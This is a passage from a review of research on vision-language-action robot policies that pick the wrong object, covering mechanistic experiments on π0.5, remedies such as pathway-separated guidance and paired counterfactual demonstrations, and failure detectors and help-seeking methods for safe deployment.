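An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this. In the main evaluation, the twelve policies were always asked for the smaller block in the scene with two sizes, and they succeeded 77 per cent of the time. In the plate scene, they were always asked for the block on the plate, and they succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time. In both scenes they had mostly taken the object they preferred, but someone comparing the two scores might conclude that they understood size and not location.

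### Missing skills and unfamiliar scenes

Lack of skill doesn't explain why the policies failed to follow the new requests. Li and colleagues ran them on the ten RoboTwin training tasks that the scenes' skills come from, and nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70 per cent of attempts on at least nine of these tasks. The researchers also removed every pairing of a policy with a scene where a related training task went badly. In the remaining pairings, the policies followed every request 3.1 per cent of the time.

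The new scenes might also have confused the policies, so Li and colleagues went back to unmodified training tasks and changed only the instructions. In two tasks with coloured blocks, they asked six policies to "pick up the blue block". Across 100 runs, five of the six never moved the blue block first, and they moved the red one first in 99. In a third task, the robot normally arranges three blocks by size. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of the runs, the policy went on to finish arranging all three.

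In all three tasks, the policies favoured the block that the demonstrations handle first. Li and colleagues predicted this for the size task before they saw its results, which makes the explanation more convincing than one found afterwards. The evidence is still only a correlation, and confirming the explanation would require retraining the policies on demonstrations that begin with another block.

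The training data give a simple reason why the policies ignore such requests. Each of these RoboTwin tasks has a single goal, and its instructions only reword that goal, so the policies never needed the instructions to choose between blocks. The results are therefore strong evidence about what narrow fine-tuning does to a policy, but weaker evidence about what VLAs could learn from demonstrations that pair one scene with several requests.

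Two policies did follow requests that named a colour. In a scene with red, green and blue blocks, LingBot-VA took the right block under all three requests from all ten starting states, and π0.5 did so from six of ten. Both were reportedly trained on the same RoboTwin demonstrations as most of the other policies, so their success must come from something else, such as earlier training or model design. Neither did well on the other requests. Over all ten scenes, LingBot-VA followed every request from 17 per cent of starting states and π0.5 from 8 per cent.

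In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared π0.5 with Motus, a policy that predicts a short video of the near future along with its actions. From each starting layout, they asked once for the red block and once for the blue. π0.5 succeeded at both requests in 29 of 40 pairs, and Motus in one, although Motus succeeded in 40 per cent of single attempts. Motus touched the red block first in 26 of 40 attempts, and in 22 of 40 after the red and blue blocks had changed places. Its preference for the red block therefore partly persisted when the block moved, as it would in goal misgeneralisation.

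In all 77 of Motus's predicted videos that the researchers could interpret, the arm approached the block it later touched, but in 46 of them this was the wrong block. Checking only whether the robot's behaviour matched its predictions would have missed these 46 errors.

If policies fail because they choose the wrong object, another system might make the choice. Li and colleagues let an AI agent select the target and a policy called DM0.5 carry out the movement. On its own, DM0.5 did not follow every request from any starting state in the three scenes. When the agent chose the target, DM0.5 followed every request from seven of ten starting states in the first scene, six in the second and three in the third. This supports the claim in object-relative research that selecting an object can be separated from acting on it. However, they tested only one policy, and the third scene's result shows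 that a good choice of target isn't always enough.

The same paper also reports a version of the test on LIBERO's Object suite. Two policies trained on LIBERO followed a changed request in at least 99 per cent of runs when the requested object stood in one of two positions that targets had occupied in training. When it stood elsewhere, one policy followed the request in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. The policies did use the instruction, but apparently to choose between positions familiar from training.

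### Sound intentions and poor execution

*From Intention to Execution* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. In 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes and wording, it found that VLAs often moved towards the right object but then failed to grasp or place it. This suggests that the policies had inherited a sound understanding of what to do from the vision-language model, and that their weakness was in executing the movements.

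Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which other objects are on the table. If a scene has only one object to pick up and one place to put it, a policy can reach for the right object without using the instruction. It can choose the wrong object only if another is present, and is most likely to do so when that other object belongs to a task it was trained on. LIBERO-CF shows both patterns in the same policy, π0. With the training object removed, π0 touched the requested object in 92.7 per cent of attempts but completed the task in only 51.1 per cent, a gap of the kind that *From Intention to Execution* describes. When the training object was present, π0 touched the requested object in only 70.9 per cent of attempts.

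How researchers define a choice also matters, because an arm can approach or brush against an object without having selected it. In a smaller study by Li and colleagues, with five policies and two AI agents, 21 attempts succeeded after the robot had first touched a wrong object, and in 15 of those the wrong object had moved less than 5 cm. The study also used a stricter test, which object moved first, to classify 105 failures on tasks of picking one object from several. The robot had chosen correctly in 39 of them, chosen wrongly in 51 and moved nothing in 15. Poor execution and wrong choices are both common, and a single success rate does not distinguish between them.

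Apart from the small real-robot trials with π0.5, all these experiments took place in simulators. Real cameras and contacts would probably add execution failures. They might also change which cues a policy relies on, because real scenes vary in ways that simulated ones don't. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to a real kitchen.

### Misreading the scene or disregarding the request

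Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong choice of object can't by itself show whether a robot misread the scene or disregarded the request. Misperception is an unlikely explanation in the size task. The policies that finished sorting after a request for the largest block had nearly always started with the smallest, and a policy must be able to tell three blocks apart to sort them by size. They may not have linked the word "largest" to a block, or they may have made the link but followed the practised sequence anyway. Misperception is more plausible in the plate scene, because no training task had required the policies to notice which of two similar blocks stood on a plate. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the image and the movement.

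## What sends the arm to the wrong object, and what corrects it

When a robot is asked for the mug but takes the bowl, there are at least three possible causes. The model may have repeated the task it was trained on in that scene, regardless of the instruction. It may have associated the instruction with the place where the mug stood during training. Or training on robot data may have destroyed its ability to find a named object in an image. The right repair depends on the cause, because the model has to regain this ability if it was lost, but otherwise only has to rely on it more.

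### Has the policy lost the meaning of the words?

In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on a real arm to pick up a green mug, then asked it for a pink mug of the same shape. The arm reached for the green mug in 90 per cent of attempts. They conclude that training on the demonstrations erased what the vision-language model had learned about colour.

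One remedy keeps a frozen copy of the original vision-language model and penalises the policy for drifting from it. Both networks process the same image and instruction, and the penalty is the average squared difference between their internal activations at every layer. Another added loss trains the model to name the main direction of the demonstrated movement, such as "left" or "up". When objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO, this raised success from the starting policy's 2.3 per cent to 22.6 per cent.

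Lost knowledge could explain the mug result, but the result doesn't establish it. A policy that could still tell pink from green might behave the same way if it had never needed colour to choose a mug. Dalal and colleagues also tested a version whose vision-language model stayed frozen, so training could not overwrite its knowledge, and it never succeeded after an exchange. That version did worse on other tests too, so its features may have been hard to turn into actions. Its failure still counts against lost knowledge as a full explanation, because keeping the original knowledge intact was evidently not enough.

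### Separating the scene from the instruction

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, recording where the gripper first closes. When the requested object swapped places with another, five of the VLAs closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts and never on the object. π0.5 closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 attempts and on the moved object in 42.

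This test does not show which cue sent the arm to the old place, because when the request is for soup, the soup's usual place is also where the arm always goes in that scene. The researchers therefore left the scene as it was and gave the policy the training instruction for another object in it. Suppose the arm has always fetched soup from spot A in this scene, and the new request is for butter. The butter is at spot C here but was at spot B in the butter demonstrations. A policy that follows the scene will go to A, one that links the word "butter" to a place will go to B, and one that finds the butter will go to C.

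| Policy | Attempts | Place of the scene's usual task (A) | Requested object's training place (B) | Requested object (C) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Three policies mostly went to A, which is a *scene shortcut*. The three from Physical Intelligence mostly went to B, which is an *instruction shortcut*, so changing the words changed their movements but sent them to a remembered place.

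LIBERO's demonstrations permit both, since outside the Goal suite either cue is usually enough to identify the task, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Where the name directs attention

These models break their input into *tokens*, such as pieces of words and patches of an image. A mechanism called *attention* lets each token take in information from others, and weights determine how much comes from each. If a model can locate a wine bottle from its name, the tokens for "wine bottle" should give extra weight to the image patches that show the bottle, wherever it is.

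When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the bottle. Across nine objects, the name tokens in π0.5 gave the moved object 6.4 times as much weight as an average patch, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in the four other policies measured.

The difference arose before any LIBERO training. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside all three Physical Intelligence policies, directs attention to the moved object. The general version of π0.5, which has not been trained on LIBERO, does too, but the general versions of π0 and π0-FAST do not. Those two policies therefore lost the ability during robot pretraining. π0.5 also learned to locate objects in web images during pretraining, which may have protected the ability, but the models differ in other ways too.

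π0.5 thus attends to the moved object and usually reaches for the old place anyway. Attention weights can't show whether the information about the object's new position affects the movement at all. To find out, the researchers blocked parts of the network.

### Cutting the two pathways

In π0.5, an instruction can affect the movement through two pathways. In the *grounding pathway*, information passes from the words to the image tokens, and then to the action tokens, which produce the movement. It is called grounding because it can mark the named object in the current image. In the *direct pathway*, information passes straight from the words to the action tokens. The researchers cut each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

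If the policy did not use the object's new position, cutting the grounding pathway would not change the number of correct reaches. Each row of this table covers 200 attempts after an exchange.

| Pathways cut in π0.5 | Gripper first closes on the moved object | Gripper first closes at its training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
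| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because it excludes two tasks in which the moved object landed on another object's usual spot, where an arm might go only because it had learned to reach there. The last column includes those two tasks, so it can exceed the first.

The grounding pathway guides the arm, but the direct pathway often outweighs it. A repeat with 250 attempts per condition gave the same pattern. Cutting the grounding pathway reduced correct reaches from 35 to 0, while cutting the direct pathway raised them to 71. In π0, neither cut produced any correct reaches among the 200 attempts, as one would expect if π0 can no longer locate the object by name.

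In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway cut. When the object is in its usual place, both pathways send the arm to the same spot, so an ordinary benchmark cannot reveal the conflict between them.

The researchers also gave the two pathways different instructions. When the request was for orange juice, they let the action tokens read the instruction for another object while the image tokens still read the juice instruction. In 16 of 50 attempts, the gripper first closed where the other object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens read the juice instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct pathway can carry a remembered place.

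The cuts only partly separate finding from remembering. Words that the image tokens have absorbed might also trigger the memory of a familiar place, and the instruction tokens contain information from the image. With the direct pathway cut, the gripper still went to the old place first in 61 of 200 attempts.

### Strengthening one pathway and suppressing the other

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* turns the cuts into a correction called pathway-separated guidance. At each flow-matching step, π0.5 predicts a velocity $v$. The method computes this velocity three times from the same state: normally, with the grounding pathway masked, and with the direct pathway masked. Subtraction gives the effect of each pathway:

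$$v_g = v - v_{\text{grounding masked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct masked}}$$

To see how to combine these, suppose that the effects simply add up, so that $v = u + g + d$, where $u$ does not depend on the instruction, $g$ comes through the grounding pathway and $d$ through the direct one. Then $v_g = g$ and $v_d = d$. To multiply $g$ by $1+a$ and $d$ by $1-b$, the policy should follow

$$\tilde v = u + (1+a)\,g + (1-b)\,d = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

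The researchers use $b = 1$, which removes the direct effect, and $a = 5$, which makes the grounding effect six times as strong. In a real network the effects may not simply add together, so the rule has to be tested.

Suppose the object has moved to the right, and rightward velocities are positive. If $u = 0$, $g = 0.5$ and $d = -3$, the ordinary velocity is −2.5, towards the old place. The new rule gives −2.5 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 = 3, towards the object. The guidance from *When Vision Overrides Language* amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, so at its usual strength of 1.5 it gives 1.5 × (−2.5) = −3.75, which moves the arm faster towards the old place.

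Something similar happened with the soup in the experiments. Whole-instruction guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that had taken the soup's place. Over larger sets of LIBERO tasks, the results in per cent were:

| Test | π0.5 | With whole-instruction guidance | With pathway-separated guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO, success | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
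| Exchanged positions, Object suite, right object reached first | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| Exchanged positions, Object suite, success | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Exchanged positions, three suites, success | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Changed request, three suites, success | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |

The Object figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because some of the test episodes were also used to select $a$ and $b$. In episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used for selection, success rose from 13.9 to 28.2 per cent.

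The correction needs no training and no information about where the object is, but it increases the time per decision from a sixth of a second to about a quarter. Because it leaves the network's weights unchanged, the policy must already have had much of the skill it needed. π0.5 was capable of the intended task for several objects in these scenes, which matters for diagnosing goal misgeneralisation.

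The gains depend on the object. In 50 attempts per object, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 for the milk but stayed at 0 for the ketchup, salad dressing and barbecue sauce. The barbecue sauce's name drew hardly any more attention to the sauce than to other objects, so the method had little to amplify. On π0, the method produced six correct reaches and no successes in 500 attempts.

Distance also limits the correction. When objects in the Goal suite were moved by more than 30 centimetres, the correction raised the share of attempts that reached the correct object from 24 to 50 per cent, and the share that completed the task from 6 to 13 per cent. When the researchers pushed the arm towards the object's true position, it reached the object in 81 per cent of attempts but still completed the task in only 18 per cent. Many of the remaining failures at this distance are therefore capability failures.

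### What the arm did in 381 altered tasks

Where the gripper first closes shows which object the arm reached for, but not which task it then carried out. Chen and colleagues made 381 recordings of π0.5 attempting LIBERO tasks altered to have a new verb, object, destination or layout. A person compared each recording with the original task, the altered one and the other tasks in the training data.

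| What π0.5 did | Number of recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the scene's original task | 200 | 52% |
| Carried out another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Followed the altered task, exactly or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Collapsed into incoherent movement | 16 | 4% |

Familiar behaviour appeared in 69 per cent of the recordings. The share was 87 per cent after excluding two kinds of change under which a familiar movement could still be right. A second person independently labelled 117 of the recordings, and the two labellers agreed in 91 per cent of them on whether the behaviour was familiar. Another VLA, GR00T-N1.7, showed familiar behaviour in 73 per cent of the same tests, so the pattern is not unique to π0.5.

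When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once in the Goal suite, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 recordings. A policy that ignored the words would have carried out the original task. When they gave it a new destination in the Spatial suite, it still used the original placement in all 30 recordings. Chen and colleagues interpret both results as instruction-action binding, while vision still adjusts how the arm carries out the familiar movement.

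A small test with the Object suite separates the choice of object from this adjustment. The researchers put another object in the requested one's usual place, then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. In all nine attempts, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. A fixed replay would have gone to the original spot, so the arm was using vision to track the wrong object.

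Chen and colleagues also report a fault in LIBERO-PRO. The released code takes the instruction from a file name, so when a test rewords or changes the instruction, the policy still receives the original words while the scoring program checks for the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. In results from the uncorrected code, a low score on changed instructions or a stable score on reworded ones is therefore weak evidence of how a policy handles language. Scores on exchanged positions are still valid.

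With the fault corrected, π0.5 completed 11 to 53 per cent of the changed requests, depending on the suite. The tasks were feasible, since a program that read the instruction and knew every object's position completed 90 per cent in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11. The corrected scores are close to those in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. For exchanged positions in the Object suite, for example, the two groups measured success rates of 18.2 and 16.6 per cent.

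### Replacing the internal state

Chen and colleagues tested whether an internal state accounts for these choices, using 45 recordings in which π0.5 had carried out some other familiar task. For each recording, they compared the state that the altered instruction produced with the states that the ten training instructions produced with the same image. In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest state belonged to the task the robot had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases.

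π0.5's vision-language part processes the images and the instruction and stores the result, which the action expert uses to produce movements. The researchers then replaced this stored result at every decision with one computed from another task's instruction and first image, leaving the robot's surroundings unchanged. They tried all 50 suitable pairs of tasks in the Object suite, four times each.

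With the replacement, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object than the original one in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none without it. The arm completed the original task in all 200 attempts without the replacement but in none with it, and it never completed the other task either. One likely reason is that the replacement stayed fixed at a first image from a different scene, so the action expert no longer received up-to-date visual information for grasping. Results were similar for GR00T-N1.7, with 121 of 200 attempts redirected and none completed.

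The stored state therefore influences where the arm goes. The experiment doesn't show that the words alone are responsible, because the replacement included both an image and an instruction. The experiment also combines the two pathways that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* cuts separately. In another test, Chen and colleagues compared words with images, using recorded frames from a real robot. Replacing only the instruction changed the target of the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing only the image changed it in about a fifth.

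### Why more of the same demonstrations cannot help

Chen and colleagues trace this behaviour to what they call *conditional action support*, the range of movements demonstrated for a given instruction. If the demonstrations for "put the bowl on the plate" always show nearly the same movement, a policy can fit them either by finding the bowl or by repeating the movement it learned for that instruction.

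The flow-matching target is the average of $a - a_0$, movement minus noise. Let $s$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $k(\ell)$ the training instruction most like it. If the instruction nearly determines the movement, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, k(\ell)]$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the scene, so a policy that looks up the movement can reach almost the same loss as one that finds the bowl.

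Suppose a movement is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and every demonstration goes left. At $t = 0$ the network receives the noise $a_0$ itself, so both policies can predict $-1 - a_0$ exactly. Both have zero error on every demonstration, and their errors would still be equal after a thousand more leftward demonstrations.

If we add an equal number of demonstrations with the same instruction, but with the bowl on the other side and the arm going right, a policy that uses the scene still has no error. At $t = 0$, a policy that uses only the instruction can do no better than predict the average, $0 - a_0$. This gives a squared error of 1 on every demonstration, so the training loss now favours the policy that looks for the bowl.

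Experiments support this argument. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the original LIBERO demonstrations. Even with all the demonstrations, its success rate when positions were swapped or requests changed was at least 34 percentage points below its ordinary success rate in every suite. Further training by reinforcement learning in the original scenes changed these scores by less than 4 points.

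### Demonstrations in pairs

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but a different scene and movement. For LIBERO, a program mirrors or shifts the objects, transforms the gripper's path to match, and runs the result in the simulator. It keeps only the attempts that complete the task, because a mirrored path can be impossible for an arm whose base has not moved.

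Training can draw on the enlarged collection at random, or it can use both halves of a pair in the same update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}} = L(s, \ell, a) + L(s', \ell, a')$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary imitation loss, $s'$ is the changed scene and $a'$ is the movement it requires. The formula makes the network learn from both cases at once, but doesn't require mirrored scenes to produce mirrored actions.

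In an early version of the data for the Object suite, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. They attribute this to the main landmarks staying in similar parts of the image, so that the network received contradictory movements for scenes that looked nearly the same. Success on the ordinary tasks stayed above 93 per cent when they mirrored the scenes from left to right instead, or added a shift after the front-to-back mirror.

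A useful pair therefore needs a visible difference that the policy can use to choose between movements. Such a difference was not enough in these early trials on a single suite, where success with exchanged positions stayed below 8 per cent even for the versions that kept their ordinary skill. Success rose in the main experiment, which trained one policy on all four suites.

| Exchanged positions, success | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
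|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Added ECT demonstrations, drawn at random | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| Added ECT demonstrations, trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

All three versions used the same number of updates and examples per update, and each figure is an average over three training runs. The new demonstrations account for most of the gain. Training in pairs added 2 to 5 points in three suites and nothing in the Object suite. Its effect is hard to interpret because pairing also changed the balance between old and new demonstrations and gave both halves of a pair the same noise.

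CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, already contains suitable pairs because its drawer, switch and other fixtures are in different places in different training scenes. Pairing the existing demonstrations let π0.5 complete five tasks in a row in 76 per cent of test sequences, up from 58 per cent. Each method was trained only once.

### Four layouts on a real table

The real-robot experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that varying the layout can correct wrong-object errors that repeating demonstrations in one layout can't. A robot arm had to put one of four objects into a box, and every policy was trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy was trained on 100 per object in a single layout. The ECT policies were trained on 25 per object in each of four layouts, which people had set up and demonstrated by hand.

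| Test on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts, drawn at random | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans exchanged | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

One of the four training layouts matched the swap of the two cans, so the researchers trained separate ECT policies without that layout for the last row. The improvement over the single layout is much too large to be chance. The gap between 30 and 35 successes is less certain because each had only 40 trials.

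The policy succeeded 35 times in positions that none of the four layouts contained. If it had merely memorised four movements per instruction instead of one, and used the layout to choose among them, that would explain its good results in the four layouts but not these 35 successes.

ECT helps least with distinctions that its demonstrations don't require. When Spatial instructions named a new destination, the released π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 attempts, while the ECT policy did so in 3 of 30. When they named a new object, both policies usually still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training names the same black bowl, so nothing taught the policy to choose an object by name in those tasks. On average, success on changed requests rose only from 21 to 28 per cent with ECT.

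### How the two accounts fit together

In both accounts, π0.5 responds to words and images but combines them badly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also suggests why the arm can track the wrong object when that object is displaced. The name tokens attend to the requested object at any distance, but the action tokens attend to it less the further it is from the gripper. Once the arm has set off for a familiar place, what the model sees near the gripper can correct the arm's aim by a few centimetres but does not redirect it across the table.

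*Seeing Is Not Reaching* argues that the instruction prompts the policy to recall a place, while Chen and colleagues argue that it prompts a whole family of movements. The gripper's first closing is consistent with both, but the recordings favour the second view because the arm often went on to finish the familiar task. It is harder to tell from the recordings whether the policy is responding to the instruction or the scene. If it repeats the original task after one word of the instruction has changed, it may be following the scene or treating the new instruction as the old one.

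Guidance relies on the policy already being able to find the object, and adjusts how much that ability affects the arm during a movement. ECT changes the demonstrations so that the policy does better in training if it finds the object. Cutting the direct pathway in a policy trained with ECT would help test how ECT works. If ECT makes the policy choose its target from the current scene, the cut should no longer produce many extra correct reaches after an exchange.

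Neither remedy makes π0.5 reliable. After ECT, its success rate with exchanged positions was still 24 to 58 points below its ordinary rate, depending on the suite. With guidance, it still failed in more than half of the attempts with exchanged positions.

### New shapes

The evidence for new shapes is much weaker. On the real arm, ECT raised success with an unseen can in new positions from 0 to 8 out of 10, but that can was a white version of a coffee can from training. The policy had to ignore the colour, but the shape and grip could stay the same. Mirroring and shifting LIBERO scenes reuses their objects, so it adds no demonstrations of new grips.

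The best evidence on guidance comes from LIBERO-CF tasks with objects absent from the LIBERO demonstrations: a Coke can, a cup, a beer, an apple and a banana. On these tasks, guidance raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 first closed on the right object from 15.5 to 25.5 per cent, and success from 6.5 to 10.8 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement in reaching came from the banana and the Coke can, while reaches for the cup and the apple hardly changed.

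For the banana, better targeting led to few additional successes. Across its three scenes, guidance raised correct first reaches from 37 to 72 per cent, but success only from 13 to 18 per cent. In one scene, the gripper closed first on the banana in 74 per cent of attempts but never got it onto the plate.

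## Making transfer to new objects safe

In a hypothetical example, a robot pours drinks in a care home. In all its demonstrations, a jug of cow's milk stood on the left of the counter and a jug of almond milk on the right. Someone swaps the jugs, and a carer then asks for a glass of cow's milk for a resident with a nut allergy.

When a robot fails clumsily, people can usually see that something has gone wrong, though the failure can still be dangerous, as with a dropped knife or a hot pan. If the robot drops the jug, the staff see the mess and nobody drinks anything. But if it pours neatly from the wrong jug and delivers the glass, nobody has a reason to step in, and a monitor that checks for a full glass on the right tray would record a success.

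Some shortcuts are easy to notice. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student describes a household robot that predicted each action mainly from its own joint positions, by continuing whatever movement was under way. It did well on held-out demonstrations, but when it had to act, it mostly jittered in place because it had never learned to start moving. This is only one anecdote, but that failure would have been obvious before anyone put the robot to work, whereas the robot with the milk could have passed weeks of trials.

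### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A robot could stop whenever it sees something unlike its training data. The system of Gupta and colleagues, which let a robot handle a pencil like a pen, checks for this with *cosine similarity*. If $\hat z$ is the embedding of the current observation and $z$ that of a training observation, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(\hat z, z) = \frac{\hat z \cdot z}{\lVert \hat z \rVert\,\lVert z \rVert}$$

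It is 1 when the two lists of numbers are the same up to scale, and lower the more they differ. Below a threshold, the system calls an expert. (The published formula uses the lowest similarity to any training observation. The highest would make more sense, because a scene is familiar if it resembles even one of them.)

Suppose an embedding has only five numbers. Four record how strongly the image shows the cow's milk, the almond milk, the counter and an unfamiliar carton, and the fifth is 1 if the cow's milk is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.

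| Scene | Embedding | Similarity to training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | (5, 5, 8, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Carton in place of the almond milk | (5, 0, 8, 5, 1) | 0.78 |
| Jugs exchanged | (5, 5, 8, 0, −1) | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the robot would ask for help with the carton, although its usual movement would fetch the right milk. It would serve the almond milk without asking.

These numbers are invented, and a real embedding might separate the scenes better. Researchers do not appear to have tested such a detector on familiar objects that have swapped places, so its weakness there is inferred. The closest experiment is in *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026), where a detector compares what the robot observes with what its model of the scene predicted. It detected accidental shifts of objects while a robot stacked blocks, poured tea and pressed a button. A sudden shift differs from the prediction,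 but jugs swapped overnight may not, because the predictions would start from the new arrangement.

Using the policy's own embedding may make the problem worse. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a tool for a shop robot that measures how far the robot's encoded state is from the encoded states in its training data. Training the policy teaches the encoder to compress whatever the policy can ignore. The developers consider this an advantage, because a large distance then suggests that the policy will struggle. But if an image encoder is trained in the same way, and the policy ignores which jug is which, the encoder may also lose the difference between the jugs.

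Lowering the alarm threshold also has a drawback because, according to *PREFAIL* (2026), detectors of this kind already tend to predict failure too early in an attempt. The paper describes an alternative, FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are widely spread. A policy that always reaches left has no such spread, so FIPER would probably not raise an alarm about the milk.

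### Asking for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could prevent goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a misplaced coin. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, and a mentor with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

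The agent asked for help when a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the chosen action, the raw network scores behind each of these, and the entropy of all the action probabilities. They set the thresholds at percentiles of each measure's values on the training levels. The 20th percentile, for example, led to requests at about 20 per cent of steps.

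The agent did better with each of the five measures than with no help, and none was clearly better than the others. But it mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A care-home robot that did the same would usually ask which jug to use after serving the drink.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when given the game's images, but did better when given the agent's internal representation of them. Asking the mentor for help at random moments worked about as well as Deep-SVDD and much better than the uncertainty measures. They suspect that random requests brought in the mentor early enough to guide the agent to the coin.

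To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that saw the images asked at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked mostly near ledges, at 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

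That may be slightly too strong, since the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than if it had been invisible. Still, such a faint trace of the coin is of little use to a detector. Some robot policies may provide a stronger signal. In π0.5, the name of a moved object directs attention to the object's new position even when the arm goes to the old one. It would be worth testing whether a detector that compared the attended position with the arm's destination could catch the error before the gripper closes.

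*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a related problem in robots that choose among several skills. A language model planned the tasks and sometimes proposed a skill that made no sense, such as picking up the table. The networks that estimate each skill's value had never trained on such requests and rated some of them highly, so the robot selected them. Comparing several of these networks exposed the mistake, because the variance of their estimates was about ten times as large as for familiar requests. The robot could then reject the skill or ask a person. Comparing networks might not expose the error with the milk, because networks that learned from the same demonstrations could all agree on the left-hand jug.

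### Failure detectors for VLAs

Other detectors learn to recognise failure from a policy's internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's activations during successful and failed attempts. In LIBERO's Long suite, the network trained on seven of the ten tasks and was tested on detecting failures in the other three. The paper also includes similar tests in the SIMPLER simulator.

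They measured accuracy as the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Two versions averaged 82 and 81 per cent on familiar simulated tasks, and 77 and 78 per cent on unseen ones. The best method based on distance between embeddings fell from 81 to 74 per cent.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects likely failures without training on failed attempts. It combines a measure of how far the VLA's internal features are from those in training with a check on whether successive action chunks agree. A large distance and disagreement between chunks are both reasonable signs that a robot is in difficulty, but an arm that moves steadily to the wrong jug in a familiar-looking kitchen may show neither.

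Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, study whether a detector can warn of a failure in time. They had an AI model, Gemini, watch videos of failed attempts and label when each failure began and which of ten types it was. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed attempt before the failure began.

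The table shows the share of failures that each detector caught before they began, averaged over settings that raise false alarms in 0 to 40 per cent of successful attempts. Raising the alarm at random at the start of an attempt would score 20 per cent.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE (LSTM version), unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO with partly hidden objects, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 34.9% |
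| The same, GR00T-N1.7 | 70.5% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

On unseen tasks, the detectors therefore caught about half or more of the failures too late or not at all, and on the real robot they did little better than random alarms.

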